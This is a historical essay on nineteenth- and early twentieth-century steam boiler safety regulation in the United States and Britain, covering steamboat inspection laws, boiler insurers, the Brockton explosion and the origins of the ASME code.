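The Act applied only to passenger boats, and it left out ferries, tugs and towing boats. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* wrongly said in 1853 that it also left out every steamer under 150 tons. Small steamers were exempt only if they used canals. Boats without passengers stayed under the weak rules of 1838 for years.

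### The Evans safety guard

The 1852 Act required owners to fit "alloyed metals" that would melt when a boiler got too hot. Congress did not name a product, but the Treasury Department, which ran the inspection service, chose the Evans Patent Safety Guard. Its inventor was Cadwallader Evans of Pittsburgh, a son of the high-pressure engine builder Oliver Evans. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) follows the dispute through the inspection service's letters.

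The guard used a fusible alloy as a thermometer and warned the engineer when the boiler became too hot, so no one had to watch a gauge. Treasury officials liked it because it did not depend on a competent or sober engineer. It also grew out of the same line of scientific work as Bache's sealed tube. Some boatmen admired it too. Captain Thomas Haldeman, who had watched the *Knoxville* blow up at New Orleans in December 1850, wanted Congress to make the guard compulsory. He reported that the *Knoxville*'s engineer had turned down Evans's pamphlet on boiler explosions the day the boat blew up, saying that he understood his business.

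By 1855 the Treasury had put the guard on hundreds of boats, though its chemists were still working on the alloy, which had to melt at the right temperature for the guard to work. James Booth, a government chemist, had begun experiments on it only in 1854 and was still producing alloy in 1858. Engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". They also objected that the guards took away control of their own machinery and discouraged better inventions. In 1859 they began to resist openly, with St Louis as one of the centres, and by the early 1860s the guard had disappeared.

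Bernhardt concludes that the guard apparently did not work well, though he focuses more on who had the authority to decide. The engineers had a professional interest in getting rid of it, so their complaints do not prove that it failed. But several devices might have met the legal requirement, and the Treasury had narrowed it to one patented product. This left the inspectors defending that product against the people who had to use it.

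In 1871 Congress changed the requirement to a plug of pure tin, placed in the part of the boiler that the fire would overheat if the water fell too low. Tin melts at 232°C, and steam at 150 psi is about 186°C, so the plug could not melt at ordinary steam pressure, only when the water no longer covered it. Because the tin was pure, no chemist had to get a mixture right. The same law barred people from serving as inspectors if they had an interest in a patented safety device that it required.

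### The Sultana and the Act of 1871

On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* was carrying more than 2,400 people up the Mississippi, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Its boilers exploded near Memphis and the boat burned. More than 1,700 people probably died, which makes it the deadliest maritime disaster in American history.

The *Sultana* had a badly repaired boiler. A boilermaker had at first refused to patch it without more extensive work, but gave in under pressure from the crew. Corruption in the army's transport contracts encouraged overloading, and nobody stopped the boat from leaving. The 1852 Act forbade unsafe boilers and required licensed engineers to report defects or lose their licences. This was enough to have kept the boat in port, but the people who knew of the danger did not use the law.

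The following year Congress passed *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives* of passengers. It capped the working pressure of any boiler at 150 psi, which suggests that inspectors had been rating some boilers above the 110 psi of the 1852 standard. Each boat needed an extra safety valve, which the inspector set at no more than 2 psi above the allowed pressure and secured against tampering by the crew. Members of associations of owners, pilots or engineers could no longer be inspectors. The act also extended inspection to freight boats, as Congress had done for ferries and tugs in 1864.

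The *Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, which Congress passed in February 1871, put a single supervising inspector-general in charge of the whole service to produce "a correct and uniform administration" of the law. The supervising inspectors met every year as a board in Washington, and their rules had the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them, so they could now change technical requirements without waiting for Congress. Captains and chief mates, as well as engineers and pilots, needed licences.

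Boilers also had to carry steam registers, locked away from the crew, that recorded each time the pressure went over the limit and the highest pressure reached. An inspector who came once a year could then learn something about how the engineer had run the boiler between visits.

For new boilers with single-riveted seams, the Act limited the stress on the plates to a sixth of the strength of solid plate. If the seams keep three-fifths of that strength, the real factor of safety falls from six to 3.6, roughly what the 1852 standard gave. The Act improved on that standard by requiring makers to stamp each plate with its measured strength, so the allowed pressure depended on the actual metal.

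### Explosion rates before and after the laws

The historian John Burke's 1966 account of these laws became a standard one. Burke wrote that an unregulated system had failed, and that public outrage and scientists' arguments slowly persuaded a reluctant country to accept regulation. Langlois and colleagues tested his claim that the unregulated system was failing.

One study corrected newspaper counts of explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860 using steamboat directories, then divided them by the estimated distance that passengers and crew travelled. Travel grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to nearly 2.8 billion in 1860. The average explosion rate fell from 0.044 per million person-miles in 1825–29 to 0.009 in 1847–51, before the second law, but more people died each year because traffic grew. In 1852 the death rate from explosions was about 0.12 per million person-miles,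 close to the American car death rate per vehicle-mile in the 1940s. The two rates don't cover the same things, since the steamboat rate leaves out fires and sinkings.

To separate the effects of the laws from the trend, the economists used a regression to estimate how the logarithm of the explosion rate varied with time, the average age of the fleet, how crowded the boats were, and whether the 1852 law was in force. With the other factors held constant, the explosion rate was about 65 percent lower after the law, and the death rate was more than 80 percent lower. A second model, designed for counts of rare events, also showed a large drop. When they included a similar term for the 1838 Act, its effect was never statistically significant.

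They then used the pattern of 1825–51 to predict what would have happened without the second law.

| Year | Actual explosions per million person-miles | Predicted without the 1852 law |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.00218 | 0.00950 |
| 1854 | 0.00476 | 0.00812 |
| 1856 | 0.00127 | 0.00636 |
| 1858 | 0.00180 | 0.00558 |
| 1860 | 0.00216 | 0.00373 |

The predicted rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860. If the predicted rate had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached the actual 1853 rate in about 1864. On this reading, the 1852 law brought a large safety gain forward by roughly a decade.

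The study is a first draft and contains small errors. It prints identical mileage for 1828 and 1830, although the fleet had grown by more than a quarter, and it gives two different explosion rates for 1854. It also reports a value of 5.31 for a test of whether the whole pattern changed after 1852, but its own figures give about 3.9. That is still above the threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion still holds. A larger weakness is that there are only 36 yearly observations, eight of them after the law took effect, and several other things changed at about the same time. The doctor pump and glass water gauges were spreading, wrought iron was replacing cast iron in boiler ends, and fewer boats belonged to large groups of part-owners, who had less reason to supervise a crew closely.

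The economists checked for this by moving the supposed date of the break. A break in 1848 or 1850 had no significant effect, and one in 1854 or 1856 had a significant effect but a weaker one than in 1852. This makes the law the most likely cause of the sudden drop, although it cannot show which part of the law was responsible. Langlois and colleagues favour the hydrostatic test as the explanation. The Evans guard is an unlikely cause, because the rate had already fallen sharply in 1853, before the Treasury had fitted the guard widely.

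The finding on 1838 is less secure. The rate stayed between 0.020 and 0.026 every year from 1833 to 1838, fell to 0.010 in 1839, and never again went above 0.015. The first Act may have caused this, but the rate had also been about 0.010 in 1831 and 1832, before there was any law, so it may simply have returned to its earlier level after several bad years. The idea of a steady improvement is also weaker, since the rate in 1851 and 1852 was only about a third lower than in 1831 and 1832.

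Burke was therefore wrong if he meant that steamboat travel was becoming more dangerous, but right that owners left to themselves were slow to adopt precautions that worked. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have done more for safety by paying for research and publishing it than by regulating. Their own results are evidence against this, because the explosion rate did not drop sharply until inspectors began testing boilers in 1853, four years after the 10,000 copies of the Patent Commissioner's report came out.

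## Britain: owners' associations and inspecting insurers

Parliament brought train boilers under safety law in 1840 and those of passenger steamships in 1851, but it left factory boilers to their owners until 1902. In the 1860s, 483 recorded explosions of boilers on land killed 710 people. According to Bartrip's history, burst boilers killed 390 people between 1863 and 1868, while railway accidents killed 244 passengers.

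Factory inspectors could do nothing about boiler explosions. The Factory Act of 1844 required textile mills to fence their moving machinery but did not mention boilers. After a fatal explosion at Johnstone in Scotland in 1851, the local inspector called it one of those events "to which the Inspector's authority does not reach".

### Coroners' inquests

After a fatal explosion, a local jury decided the cause at an inquest. William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer and boiler maker who testified at many inquests, told MPs in 1870 that the jurors did not understand boilers and that most of the witnesses knew even less. The verdict was nearly always accidental death. Fairbairn thought owners often took this "as a licence for a repetition of neglect".

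Coroners could call an engineer as a witness, but nobody had settled who should pay. At an Oxford inquest in 1869 the jurors asked for a scientific investigation, and the coroner told them he had no authority to pay for one. In 1870 the government sent a surveyor to help the Portsmouth coroner, but a few months later it refused to pay for an expert at Barnstaple. The Home Office and the Board of Trade, the two departments that might have taken charge of boilers, each argued that the job belonged to the other.

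An explosion also tended to destroy the evidence and kill the people nearest to it. The engineer Lavington Fletcher pointed out in a letter of about 1877 that the owner and the maker both gained if the jury blamed the attendant for letting the water run low. The letter appears in a Victorian biography of Fairbairn reproduced by Electric Scotland.

### The Manchester association

At a Stockport inquest in 1851, Fairbairn suggested an association, under local or national government, that would keep registers of boilers. By 1853 he no longer wanted government involved, because he thought manufacturers would prefer to control their own boilers. He spent part of 1854 recruiting members. In January 1855, 271 steam users, out of 635 invited, founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association.

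The association was meant to prevent explosions, and Fairbairn said it should also remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Firms within 35 miles of Manchester could join for £2, plus 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Its inspectors visited each boiler five times a year, according to Fressoz, and the member received a written report. Members could also get advice on burning less coal, which gave them a reason to join even if they did not expect an explosion.

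The inspectors could only advise. The association's rules stated that members kept full responsibility for their boilers, and Fairbairn explained in 1863 that each owner was free to make the recommended repairs or not. In the same letter he reported that the association had inspected an average of 1,600 boilers a year over eight years, and that three had exploded, killing two people. That is about 2.3 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers. Three explosions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it was well below the national rate.

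Fairbairn had also wanted the association to do research. His colleagues refused, so he did it himself with public grants. He studied the tubes that carried the fire through the boiler, which had caused 119 of the explosions in Marten's list. Many engineers assumed that these tubes were stronger than the outer shell because they were narrower. Fairbairn put tubes of different sizes in a closed water bath and raised the pressure until they crumpled. He found that longer tubes could bear less pressure, and that in most boilers the tubes were only a third as strong as the shell. The remedy was to fix stiff iron rings around the tube. Two rings divided a 24-foot tube into three 8-foot lengths and made it about three times as strong.

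Engineers knew this by 1858. Nearly twenty years later Fletcher, by then the association's chief engineer, still found it very hard to persuade owners in Cornwall to fit the rings, because they believed a boiler could burst only if it ran short of water.

Few owners joined. The association had fewer than 2,000 boilers under inspection throughout the 1860s and only 2,689 by 1874, when Britain had somewhere around 90,000.

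### The inspecting insurers

If an inspected boiler burst, the association paid nothing. Its committee opposed insurance because it believed an owner who expected compensation for an explosion would take less trouble to prevent one. It held that carelessness "should be punished rather than rewarded". Many owners still wanted insurance. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left and, with a London insurer, founded the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, the first to insure boilers against explosion. By 1865 it covered more than 10,000 boilers, at least five times as many as the association inspected. Competitors followed, including the Midland company in 1862 and the National Boiler Insurance Company in 1864.

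The insurers guarded against carelessness by spending most of the premium on inspection. Fressoz reports that the first company charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and only 3 shillings for insurance. The fee covered five visits a year from an engineer, who examined the inside of the boiler on one of them. The price depended on the boiler's size and, above all, its age, because the insurers thought explosions came more from wear than from faulty construction. Their engineers noted how far corrosion had advanced since the last visit and proposed repairs.

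With these charges, 10,000 boilers brought in £1,500 a year for insurance. The company could therefore pay out £750 per explosion if two boilers exploded each year, but only £250 if six did. The low price of cover depended on the inspectors' success in preventing explosions. Fitch, an American underwriter, later wrote as a general rule in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that trying to save much on inspection was likely to increase losses by a far larger proportion.

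So an owner could get inspection and insurance together for 20 shillings a year, while the association had originally charged 30 shillings for inspection alone. The association lost business, and in 1864 it began to guarantee each boiler it had approved. By the 1870s it would cover up to £300 of damage if one exploded. It called this a pledge that its inspections were sound, but it was in effect insurance.

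The figures do not support the association's fear that insurance would make owners careless. Insured boilers had about 2 explosions a year per 10,000 in the 1860s, close to the association's own rate before it offered any guarantee. The fear was better founded where the insurer stood to pay out little. Some owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get cheap inspection, and the company sometimes decided that so small a risk was not worth a visit.

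### Insured and uninsured boilers

Fressoz puts the explosion rate for all British boilers in the 1860s at about 6 a year per 10,000, three times the rate for insured ones. Comparing insured boilers with the rest also requires the number of boilers that had no inspector. In 1870 Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers. The total number of boilers was a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The table assumes 54 explosions a year, which gives a rate of 6 per 10,000 if there were 90,000 boilers. It also assumes that 20,000 boilers were inspected and that their rate was 2 per 10,000.

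| Boilers in Britain | Rate for all boilers | Rate for inspected boilers | Rate for uninspected boilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| 150,000 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 200,000 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

If there were 200,000 boilers, the highest estimate witnesses gave Parliament in 1870, uninspected boilers were only 1.4 times as likely to explode as inspected ones. The true gap was probably wider, because explosions that killed nobody often went unrecorded, and insurers were more likely than anyone else to hear of them.

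Even a wide gap would not show that inspection caused it. Bartrip notes a suggestion made to MPs that the firms paying for inspection were the ones that looked after their boilers anyway. The insurers also turned away bad boilers. Charles Thompson, chairman of the National company, told MPs that the company could not condemn a dangerous boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of boilers that had gone on working after the company dropped them, sometimes with disastrous results. Such an explosion counted against the uninsured boilers, although an inspector had found the danger.

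Many insured owners also resisted internal inspections, the most useful part of the service, because the boiler had to be cold and empty and they did not want to stop work. Hiller said that his company then had to drop the policy or settle for inspecting the outside, which was all the French mining engineers did.

By the 1880s, insurers covered about half of British boilers. Explosions fell from 66 in 1870 to an average of 39 a year between 1882 and 1885, even though there were more boilers. Fressoz credits the insurers with the improvement. If inspection caused the whole gap in the first row of the table, raising coverage from 20,000 of 90,000 boilers to half of all boilers would have cut the national rate from 6 to about 4.6 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers. The actual rate in 1882–85, with 100,000 to 120,000 boilers in use, was between 3.3 and 3.9. On this generous assumption, wider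 coverage explains half to two-thirds of the fall.

Better boilers probably explain much of the rest. Makers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865, and in the 1870s they began drilling rivet holes and riveting by machine. They also found better ways to join the flat ends of the boiler to the shell. Bartrip suggests that more careful management and the employers' liability law of 1880 may also have contributed.

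Inspection very likely prevented some explosions. A pressure gauge does not show corrosion inside a boiler, and American steamboat explosions had dropped sharply once inspectors began yearly tests. But the threefold difference between insured boilers and the national average overstates the effect of inspection.

### Why Parliament rejected compulsory inspection

In 1866, after a boiler explosion brought down part of a textile mill, the government sent a civil engineer, Robert Rawlinson, to investigate. He proposed that owners should have a private body inspect their boilers and show the certificate to the factory inspector. He also wanted stokers to hold certificates. The plan resembled the system then beginning to take shape in Germany, where private associations inspected boilers and the state made sure that the inspections happened. The Home Secretary liked Rawlinson's plan and favoured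 a bill, but the government did not introduce one.

In April 1869, three backbench MPs from different parties introduced their own bill, which would have had the Board of Trade register, inspect and test every boiler in the country. The private inspection bodies opposed it at once. The Manchester association asked the government to give coroners two independent engineers instead. Hiller argued that government inspection would be expensive and inconvenient, and that a code of regulations would hold back improvements in boilers. The French thickness rule gave this last point some support, because it made no allowance for better metal, but the bill was about inspection and set no such rule. Hiller suggested that the government recommend companies like his own. In July, directors of another insurer went to London to lobby MPs, and in August the sponsors withdrew the bill without a debate.

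The sponsors tried again with another bill in March 1870. Fairbairn worked to defeat it and pushed instead for a select committee, a group of MPs who take evidence and report. The Commons appointed one in May, and the sponsors withdrew their bill in July.

The committee had 15 members at first and 19 later. Nine represented constituencies in Lancashire, where the association and several of the insurers were based. At least eleven came from manufacturing or merchant families, and four were cotton spinners. The chairman, the Bolton MP John Hick, also sat on the Manchester association's committee. Several members were engineers, so they knew the subject well, but many of them also had an interest in the result. Most of the evidence came from engineers, boiler makers and people connected with the inspection bodies. No trade union official testified.

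Witnesses' proposals ranged from direct government inspection to voluntary inspection backed by the threat of lawsuits. In June 1871 the committee opposed compulsory inspection of any kind. It thought that the explosions that inspection could prevent were too rare to justify compulsion, and that owners would feel less responsible for safety if the law made them accept an inspector. It recommended making owners more clearly liable, and it wanted an official inquiry into every explosion, whether or not anyone had died.

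Its first reason had some merit, since boilers killed about 70 people a year at most and mines killed many more. But Parliament had passed safety laws for the textile mills without knowing how many people the mills killed. The second reason was the association's old argument against insurance, with the government in the insurer's place. In ten years of boiler insurance there had been little sign that outside inspection made owners careless, and an inspection law can leave the owner liable for whatever goes wrong.

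A bill based on the committee's report ran out of time in 1871 and again in 1872. Bartrip blames the failure partly on a lack of steady pressure for a law. Boiler explosions happened in many trades, so no single union took up the issue. The Trades Union Congress first passed a resolution on boilers in 1875, when it called for boiler attendants to be certified. Its delegates doubted that inspection alone would protect workers from a negligent attendant.

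### The Acts of 1882 and 1890

By the mid-1870s the Manchester association had come to favour some government intervention. Fletcher wrote in about 1877 that, despite all the association's efforts, owners went on using old and dangerous boilers, and about fifty explosions a year killed between sixty and seventy people. He described the problem as how to "control the careless without hampering the careful". In 1875 and 1876 the association asked the Home Secretary for an expert tribunal that would investigate every explosion and could prosecute. It still opposed compulsory inspection of working boilers.

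An explosion at Batley in Yorkshire then killed 16 people. The owner had bought the boiler second-hand, used it for 25 years and put a large stone on the safety valve to get more pressure. The coroner's jury called the explosion an accident. MPs complained, the Home Secretary ordered a scientific inquiry, and a court at Leeds convicted the owner of manslaughter and sent him to prison for a year.

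Hugh Mason, a cotton manufacturer, had succeeded Fairbairn as the association's president. He told this story to the Commons in February 1882 when he moved a bill on boiler explosions, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He said the bill deliberately did not make inspection compulsory, because its promoters hoped owners would join an association voluntarily. He also said that no employee of a member had died in a boiler explosion. This seems to conflict with the two deaths that Fairbairn reported in 1863, unless neither victim worked for a member.

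Joseph Chamberlain, the President of the Board of Trade, supported the bill, arguing that knowing the causes of railway accidents and shipwrecks was half the work of preventing them. David Mac Iver, an MP who wanted the law to encourage inspection, said the bill as it stood "would not be a bit of use". Another member, Captain Aylmer, blamed incompetent attendants and moved a clause requiring them to hold certificates, but the House rejected it. In the Lords, the Earl of Derby said bad boilers caused nearly all explosions.

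The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* became law in July. It worked in stages:

1. The owner or user of a boiler that exploded had to notify the Board of Trade within 24 hours, or pay a fine of up to £20. The form asked for the working pressure, the part that had failed and the name of whoever had last inspected or insured the boiler.
2. The Board could send an independent engineer to make a preliminary inquiry.
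3. In a serious case it could order a formal investigation in open court, before at least one engineer and one lawyer.
4. The Board published the findings. The court could make anyone it had summoned, including the owner, pay the costs.

The Act did not cover household boilers, government boilers, certified steamships or mines. It gave nobody the power to enter a factory before an explosion. Its main advantages over the inquest were that it covered explosions in which nobody had died and that engineers looked for the cause. Owners also had more reason to fear the findings, because a published report of neglect could help an injured worker sue.

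According to Hansard, the Lords heard in July 1890 that the Board received notices of explosions but "no real information as to how and why", because it could not compel owners and their employees to give evidence. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1890*, passed the following month, introduced a £10 fine for refusing to testify or produce documents. It also extended the inquiries to mines and British ships. (Bartrip writes that it also covered household and government boilers, but the Act left both exempt.) During the 1880s, union-backed bills for compulsory inspection, insurance or certificates all failed, largely because the private inspection bodies opposed them.

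### Compulsory examination from 1902

Parliament finally required inspection in the Factory and Workshop Act of 1901, which took effect on 1 January 1902. Section 11 applied to every steam boiler in a factory or workshop, and to those at docks, warehouses and some building sites. Each boiler had to have a safety valve, a steam gauge and a water gauge in proper condition. A "competent person" had to examine it thoroughly at least once every 14 months and sign a report, which the owner had to put in the factory's register within 14 days. Boilers in the service of the Crown were exempt, as were railway companies' locomotives.

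An owner who broke these rules faced a fine of up to £10, or up to £100 if someone was killed or injured as a result. The Act also gave magistrates a power that the insurers had lacked. If a factory inspector showed that a boiler was dangerous, magistrates could forbid its use until the owner repaired it. If lives were in immediate danger, they could act on the inspector's evidence alone.

The Act let owners choose the examiner rather than setting up a state inspection service. It did not define competence or require the examiner to be independent. It assumed that insurers and associations would do much of the work, since it required their chief engineers to sign their inspectors' reports as well. The new duty mattered most for uninsured boilers. Roughly half of British boilers were already insured in the 1880s, and the service their owners bought, which included an internal examination every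 year, went beyond what the Act required.

Some boilers still fell outside the Act. In 1901, in a case about compensation for injured workers, the Court of Appeal held that a farm where a steam engine ground feed for the farmer's own animals was not a factory, because he did not sell the meal. A boiler used this way probably escaped the new examination too, even though farm boilers were often small, far from any engineer and run by attendants with little training.

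## American factory boilers: from the Hartford insurer to a common code

Congress could regulate steamboat boilers because the boats travelled between states. Factory boilers stayed in one place, so any rules for them had to come from a state or city. In the 1860s the few state and city laws on boilers required only a hydrostatic test. For the next forty years the most thorough check on American factory boilers came from an insurance company.

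### Hartford Steam Boiler

In 1857 several young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, who worked with steam power formed a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club. On 30 June 1866 members of the club founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now known as HSB. According to the company's own history, the club had reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer, and that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would guarantee its quality.

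The founders had only the British insurers' short record to guide their pricing. They charged between 1 and 1.5 percent of the sum insured, depending on the pressure, with a minimum of $30 a year. In Fitch's example, a plant with two boilers at 80 psi paid $40 for $4,000 of cover. A British owner could get inspection and a little insurance for 20 shillings, or about $5 in gold, so the American minimum was high for anyone with one small boiler.

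Hartford published its inspectors' findings every month. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the report for February 1869, when the company had about 2,500 boilers under its care. The inspectors examined 332 of them and found 226 defects, including 22 overloaded safety valves. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and knocked a hole through it. The company said it had found many similar cases in places where the law required yearly inspections, because the legal test did not cover scale or corrosion.

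Hartford sold an alternative to the legal test, but its complaint was reasonable. A hydrostatic test shows that a boiler can hold a certain pressure on the day of the test, but it doesn't reveal that a plate has lost half its thickness and will lose more before the next one. Even so, yearly tests had made steamboats much safer.

The report for January 1871, reprinted by HackerNoon as *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*, covers 1,030 boilers. The inspectors looked inside only 363 and tested 106 under water pressure. They found 431 defects and judged 163 dangerous, about one for every six boilers. Fractures were the worst category, with 25 of 47 dangerous. In one boiler an inspector found a bed of hardened sediment eight inches deep, which he had to break up with a hammer and chisel. The engineer said he had cleaned the boiler three days before, and objected to a second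 examination. The inspector wrote that many owners left everything about their boilers to an engineer they assumed was reliable.

These reports advertised Hartford's services, and its inspectors decided what to call dangerous. In February 1869 they had found only half as many dangerous defects per boiler, which suggests that the standard varied or that the company was taking on worse boilers. But even if many of the 163 were less urgent than the label implied, the inspectors were finding faults that owners had missed. The company also said that it insured a boiler only after the owner had put it in good repair. As in Britain, this made the insured boilers safer than average before the regular visits had any effect.

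An insurer that pays for explosions has a reason to care how boilers are built. In 1888 the company drew up the Hartford Standards for boilers, and a year later the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications, according to Brennan's history of American boiler inspectors, *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. No law required anyone to follow them.

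Hartford had no American competitor in boiler insurance until 1883, and the first one soon failed. By 1916 thirteen companies sold it, and they spent about half of their premiums on inspection. In 1915 Hartford's inspectors reported 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. Scale and sediment, which the inspector had attacked with a chisel in 1871, made up nearly two-fifths of the total.

### The explosions of 1880

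Hartford also kept the best record of explosions in boilers it did not insure. Its list for 1880, summarised in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, has 170 explosions, which killed 259 people and injured 555.

| Where the boiler was | Explosions in 1880 |
|---|---|
| Sawing, planing and woodworking mills | 47 |
| Paper, flour, pulp and grist mills, and elevators | 19 |
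| Railway locomotives and fire engines | 18 |
| Steamboats, tugs, yachts, barges and dredges | 15 |
| Portable engines, hoists, threshers, pile drivers and cotton gins | 13 |
| Ironworks, foundries, machine shops and boiler shops | 13 |
| Distilleries, breweries, sugar houses, soap and chemical works | 10 |
| Everything else | 35 |

Woodworking mills had more than a quarter of the explosions. The list does not give the number of boilers in each trade, so it cannot alone show that sawmills were more dangerous. But 36 years later Fitch, using insurers' figures, reported that sawmill boilers exploded considerably more often than those of street railways and power companies, and attributed this partly to poor care.

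The list also does not show which of the boilers had insurance. Sawmills and farms probably had less of it because, by Fitch's account, isolated boilers cost more to inspect. An inspector in the industrial north could examine a row of boilers at one large plant, while in the south and west he travelled further and often found a single small boiler. The $30 minimum was also a larger burden on a small business. Railway locomotives were mostly uninsured too, even in 1916, although their explosions had caused heavy losses.

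### The Brockton explosion

The worst American factory explosion of the period involved an insured boiler. On the morning of 20 March 1905, about 400 people were at work in the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. A few minutes before eight, a boiler blew up and brought down the part of the building where 200 of them were working. Gas jets set fire to the wreckage, and the collapse had broken the sprinkler pipes. Fifty-eight people died and 117 were injured.

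Hartford insured the boiler, and the next month its magazine, *The Locomotive*, published a report that an enthusiast later transcribed as *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010). A firm in Cambridgeport had built the boiler in 1891. Hartford had examined it in the maker's shop, tested it at 150 psi, and insured and inspected it ever since. The last internal inspection, on 28 December 1904, was less than three months before the explosion and found no defects. As far as the records showed, the boiler then stood unused until 19 March, when the factory lit it in order to shut down its larger one.

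The New England Historical Society says the last internal inspection was about a year before the explosion and the last external one a month before. Hartford's date is more credible because the company gives the exact day from its own records and the inspector testified at the inquest nine days after the explosion.

The usual explanations, low water and excess pressure, did not fit. Massachusetts law required a fusible plug that melted when the water fell too low, and searchers found this one unmelted. The boiler had a limit of 90 psi and was running at 80. Canavan, in *The Grover Disaster*, blames an overworked boiler, because the company had added a floor to the factory, possibly without considering what the boiler could supply. A bigger factory needs more steam, but a boiler can supply it at its usual pressure by burning more coal. Heavy use may have aged the boiler faster, but overloading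 does not explain why it burst at 80 psi within a day or so of starting up.

### The crack inside the seam

The boiler tore open along a lengthwise seam, where the stress in a cylinder is greatest. It was a lap seam, in which the edge of one plate overlaps the next and rivets pass through both. Overlapping plates do not form a perfect circle, and the pull of the steam on one plate is slightly out of line with the pull on the other. The joint therefore bends a little each time the pressure rises and bends back when it drops. After years of this, a crack can start.

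The crack begins on the surface where the two plates touch and grows through the plate from that hidden side. *Lap Joint Explosions*, which compares two similar failures, describes this starting point as a regular feature. Tests in one of the two cases found nothing wrong with the steel. An inspector sees one plate from inside the boiler and the other from outside, and both look sound. The crack does not leak until it breaks through or reaches a rivet hole.

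The stress formula shows how far such a crack could go. At 80 psi, the steam in Brockton's 72-inch boiler pulled on each inch of the seam with a force of 80 × 72 ÷ 2, or 2,880 pounds. The steel was labeled as having a strength of 60,000 psi, so 0.048 inches of sound metal would be just enough to hold. The plate was 0.375 inches thick, so by this simple calculation a crack could get through almost seven-eighths of it before the boiler burst. In practice, the bending would have broken the plate somewhat sooner.

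A hydrostatic test would probably not have helped. At 120 psi, one and a half times the working pressure, the seam would need 0.072 inches of sound metal. A plate with 0.08 inches left would pass, although the crack had already gone through nearly four-fifths of its thickness, and the owner would have received a certificate for a boiler close to bursting.

At the inquest, two state inspectors and three insurance company inspectors agreed that no known test could find such a crack. All five had a professional interest in saying so, but earlier evidence supported them. In 1897 an insurer's inspector was talking with the attendant in a boiler room in Rochester, New York, when the boiler exploded at a seam behind the brickwork. According to a letter in *American Machinist*, reprinted by Farm Collector, probably nothing short of cutting up the boiler would have revealed the crack. Insurers therefore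 knew of the danger at least eight years before Brockton, but they kept covering lap-seam boilers.

The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible. He said the person morally to blame was "the man who devised this particular type of boiler".

Some steam enthusiasts dispute this verdict on the design. Jim Templin, replying to the transcription of *The Brockton Boiler Explosion*, blamed the old practice of punching rivet holes, which hardened the surrounding metal so that it cracked. British boiler makers had begun drilling the holes in the 1870s, and Templin pointed out that large lap-seam boilers had worked safely in Europe at up to 200 psi. He may be right that punching made the cracks much more common. But inspectors could enforce a ban on lap seams, because anyone could see what kind of seam a finished boiler had, whereas an inspector could not easily tell how the maker had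 made the holes.

### The Massachusetts rules

The alternative was the butt joint, in which the maker set the two plates edge to edge and riveted metal straps to both plates across the join. The shell stayed round, so the pressure bent the seam much less.

Massachusetts did not act at once, and on 6 December 1906 another lap-seam boiler exploded, this time at a factory in Lynn. The blast came before seven in the morning, when few people were at work. *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906* (2012) records a recommendation that every boiler more than 40 inches across have butt joints, and reports that public alarm led the governor to raise boiler safety in an annual address. Legislators had several proposals before them in 1907, including the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act To Provide For Better Protection Of Stationary Boilers Against Explosion* (1907) and the Massachusetts House of Representatives'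 *Resolve To Provide For Steam Boiler Investigations* (1907), which would also have provided apparatus for the boiler inspectors of the District Police.

The 1907 law set up a five-member Board of Boiler Rules and left the technical requirements to it. The Board's first rules were brief, limiting cast-iron boilers to 25 psi and covering details such as plugs and rivets. Under the current statute, as published by the Massachusetts Legislature, the Board's rules have the force of law as soon as the state fire marshal files them with the state secretary.

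Anyone can ask the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules to change a rule. According to its *522 CMR* (2017), the Board hears these petitions every May and November, and must advertise a proposed change in newspapers in six cities before it holds a second hearing. The French thickness formula of 1828 had no such procedure.

New rules could not make every existing boiler safe. On 29 December 1910 a boiler at an ice company near Pittsfield, in the west of the state, exploded and killed at least 17 people, including the engineer, William Dunn. Dunn had told his son that he did not think the boiler was fit to run but went to work anyway, according to press reports collected in US Deadly Events' *1910 — Dec 29, Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield*.

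### The ASME code

Other states wrote their own boiler laws, with differing requirements. A maker who sold boilers in several states had to satisfy each state and have that state's stamp put on the metal. C. E. Gorton, chairman of the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, said he had seen a boiler with 22 stamps.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional society founded in 1880, set up a committee in 1911 to write a common code. Brennan lists its members:

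- John A. Stevens, the chairman
- an insurance engineer, William H. Boehm
- two professors, Edward F. Miller and Rolla C. Carpenter
- an iron and steel producer, Charles L. Huston
- two boiler manufacturers, H. C. Meinholz and Richard Hammond
- a mechanical engineer, C. W. Obert

The list includes people who made boilers, made the steel for them and insured them. Nobody on it represented factory owners, boiler attendants or state inspectors. The ASME committee leaned towards the industries that supplied boilers, whereas the British select committee of 1870 had leaned towards those that used them. Suppliers had good reason to want a common code. Meeting one set of requirements costs less than meeting many, and a maker who used thick plates and good seams could no longer lose a sale to one who skimped on them.

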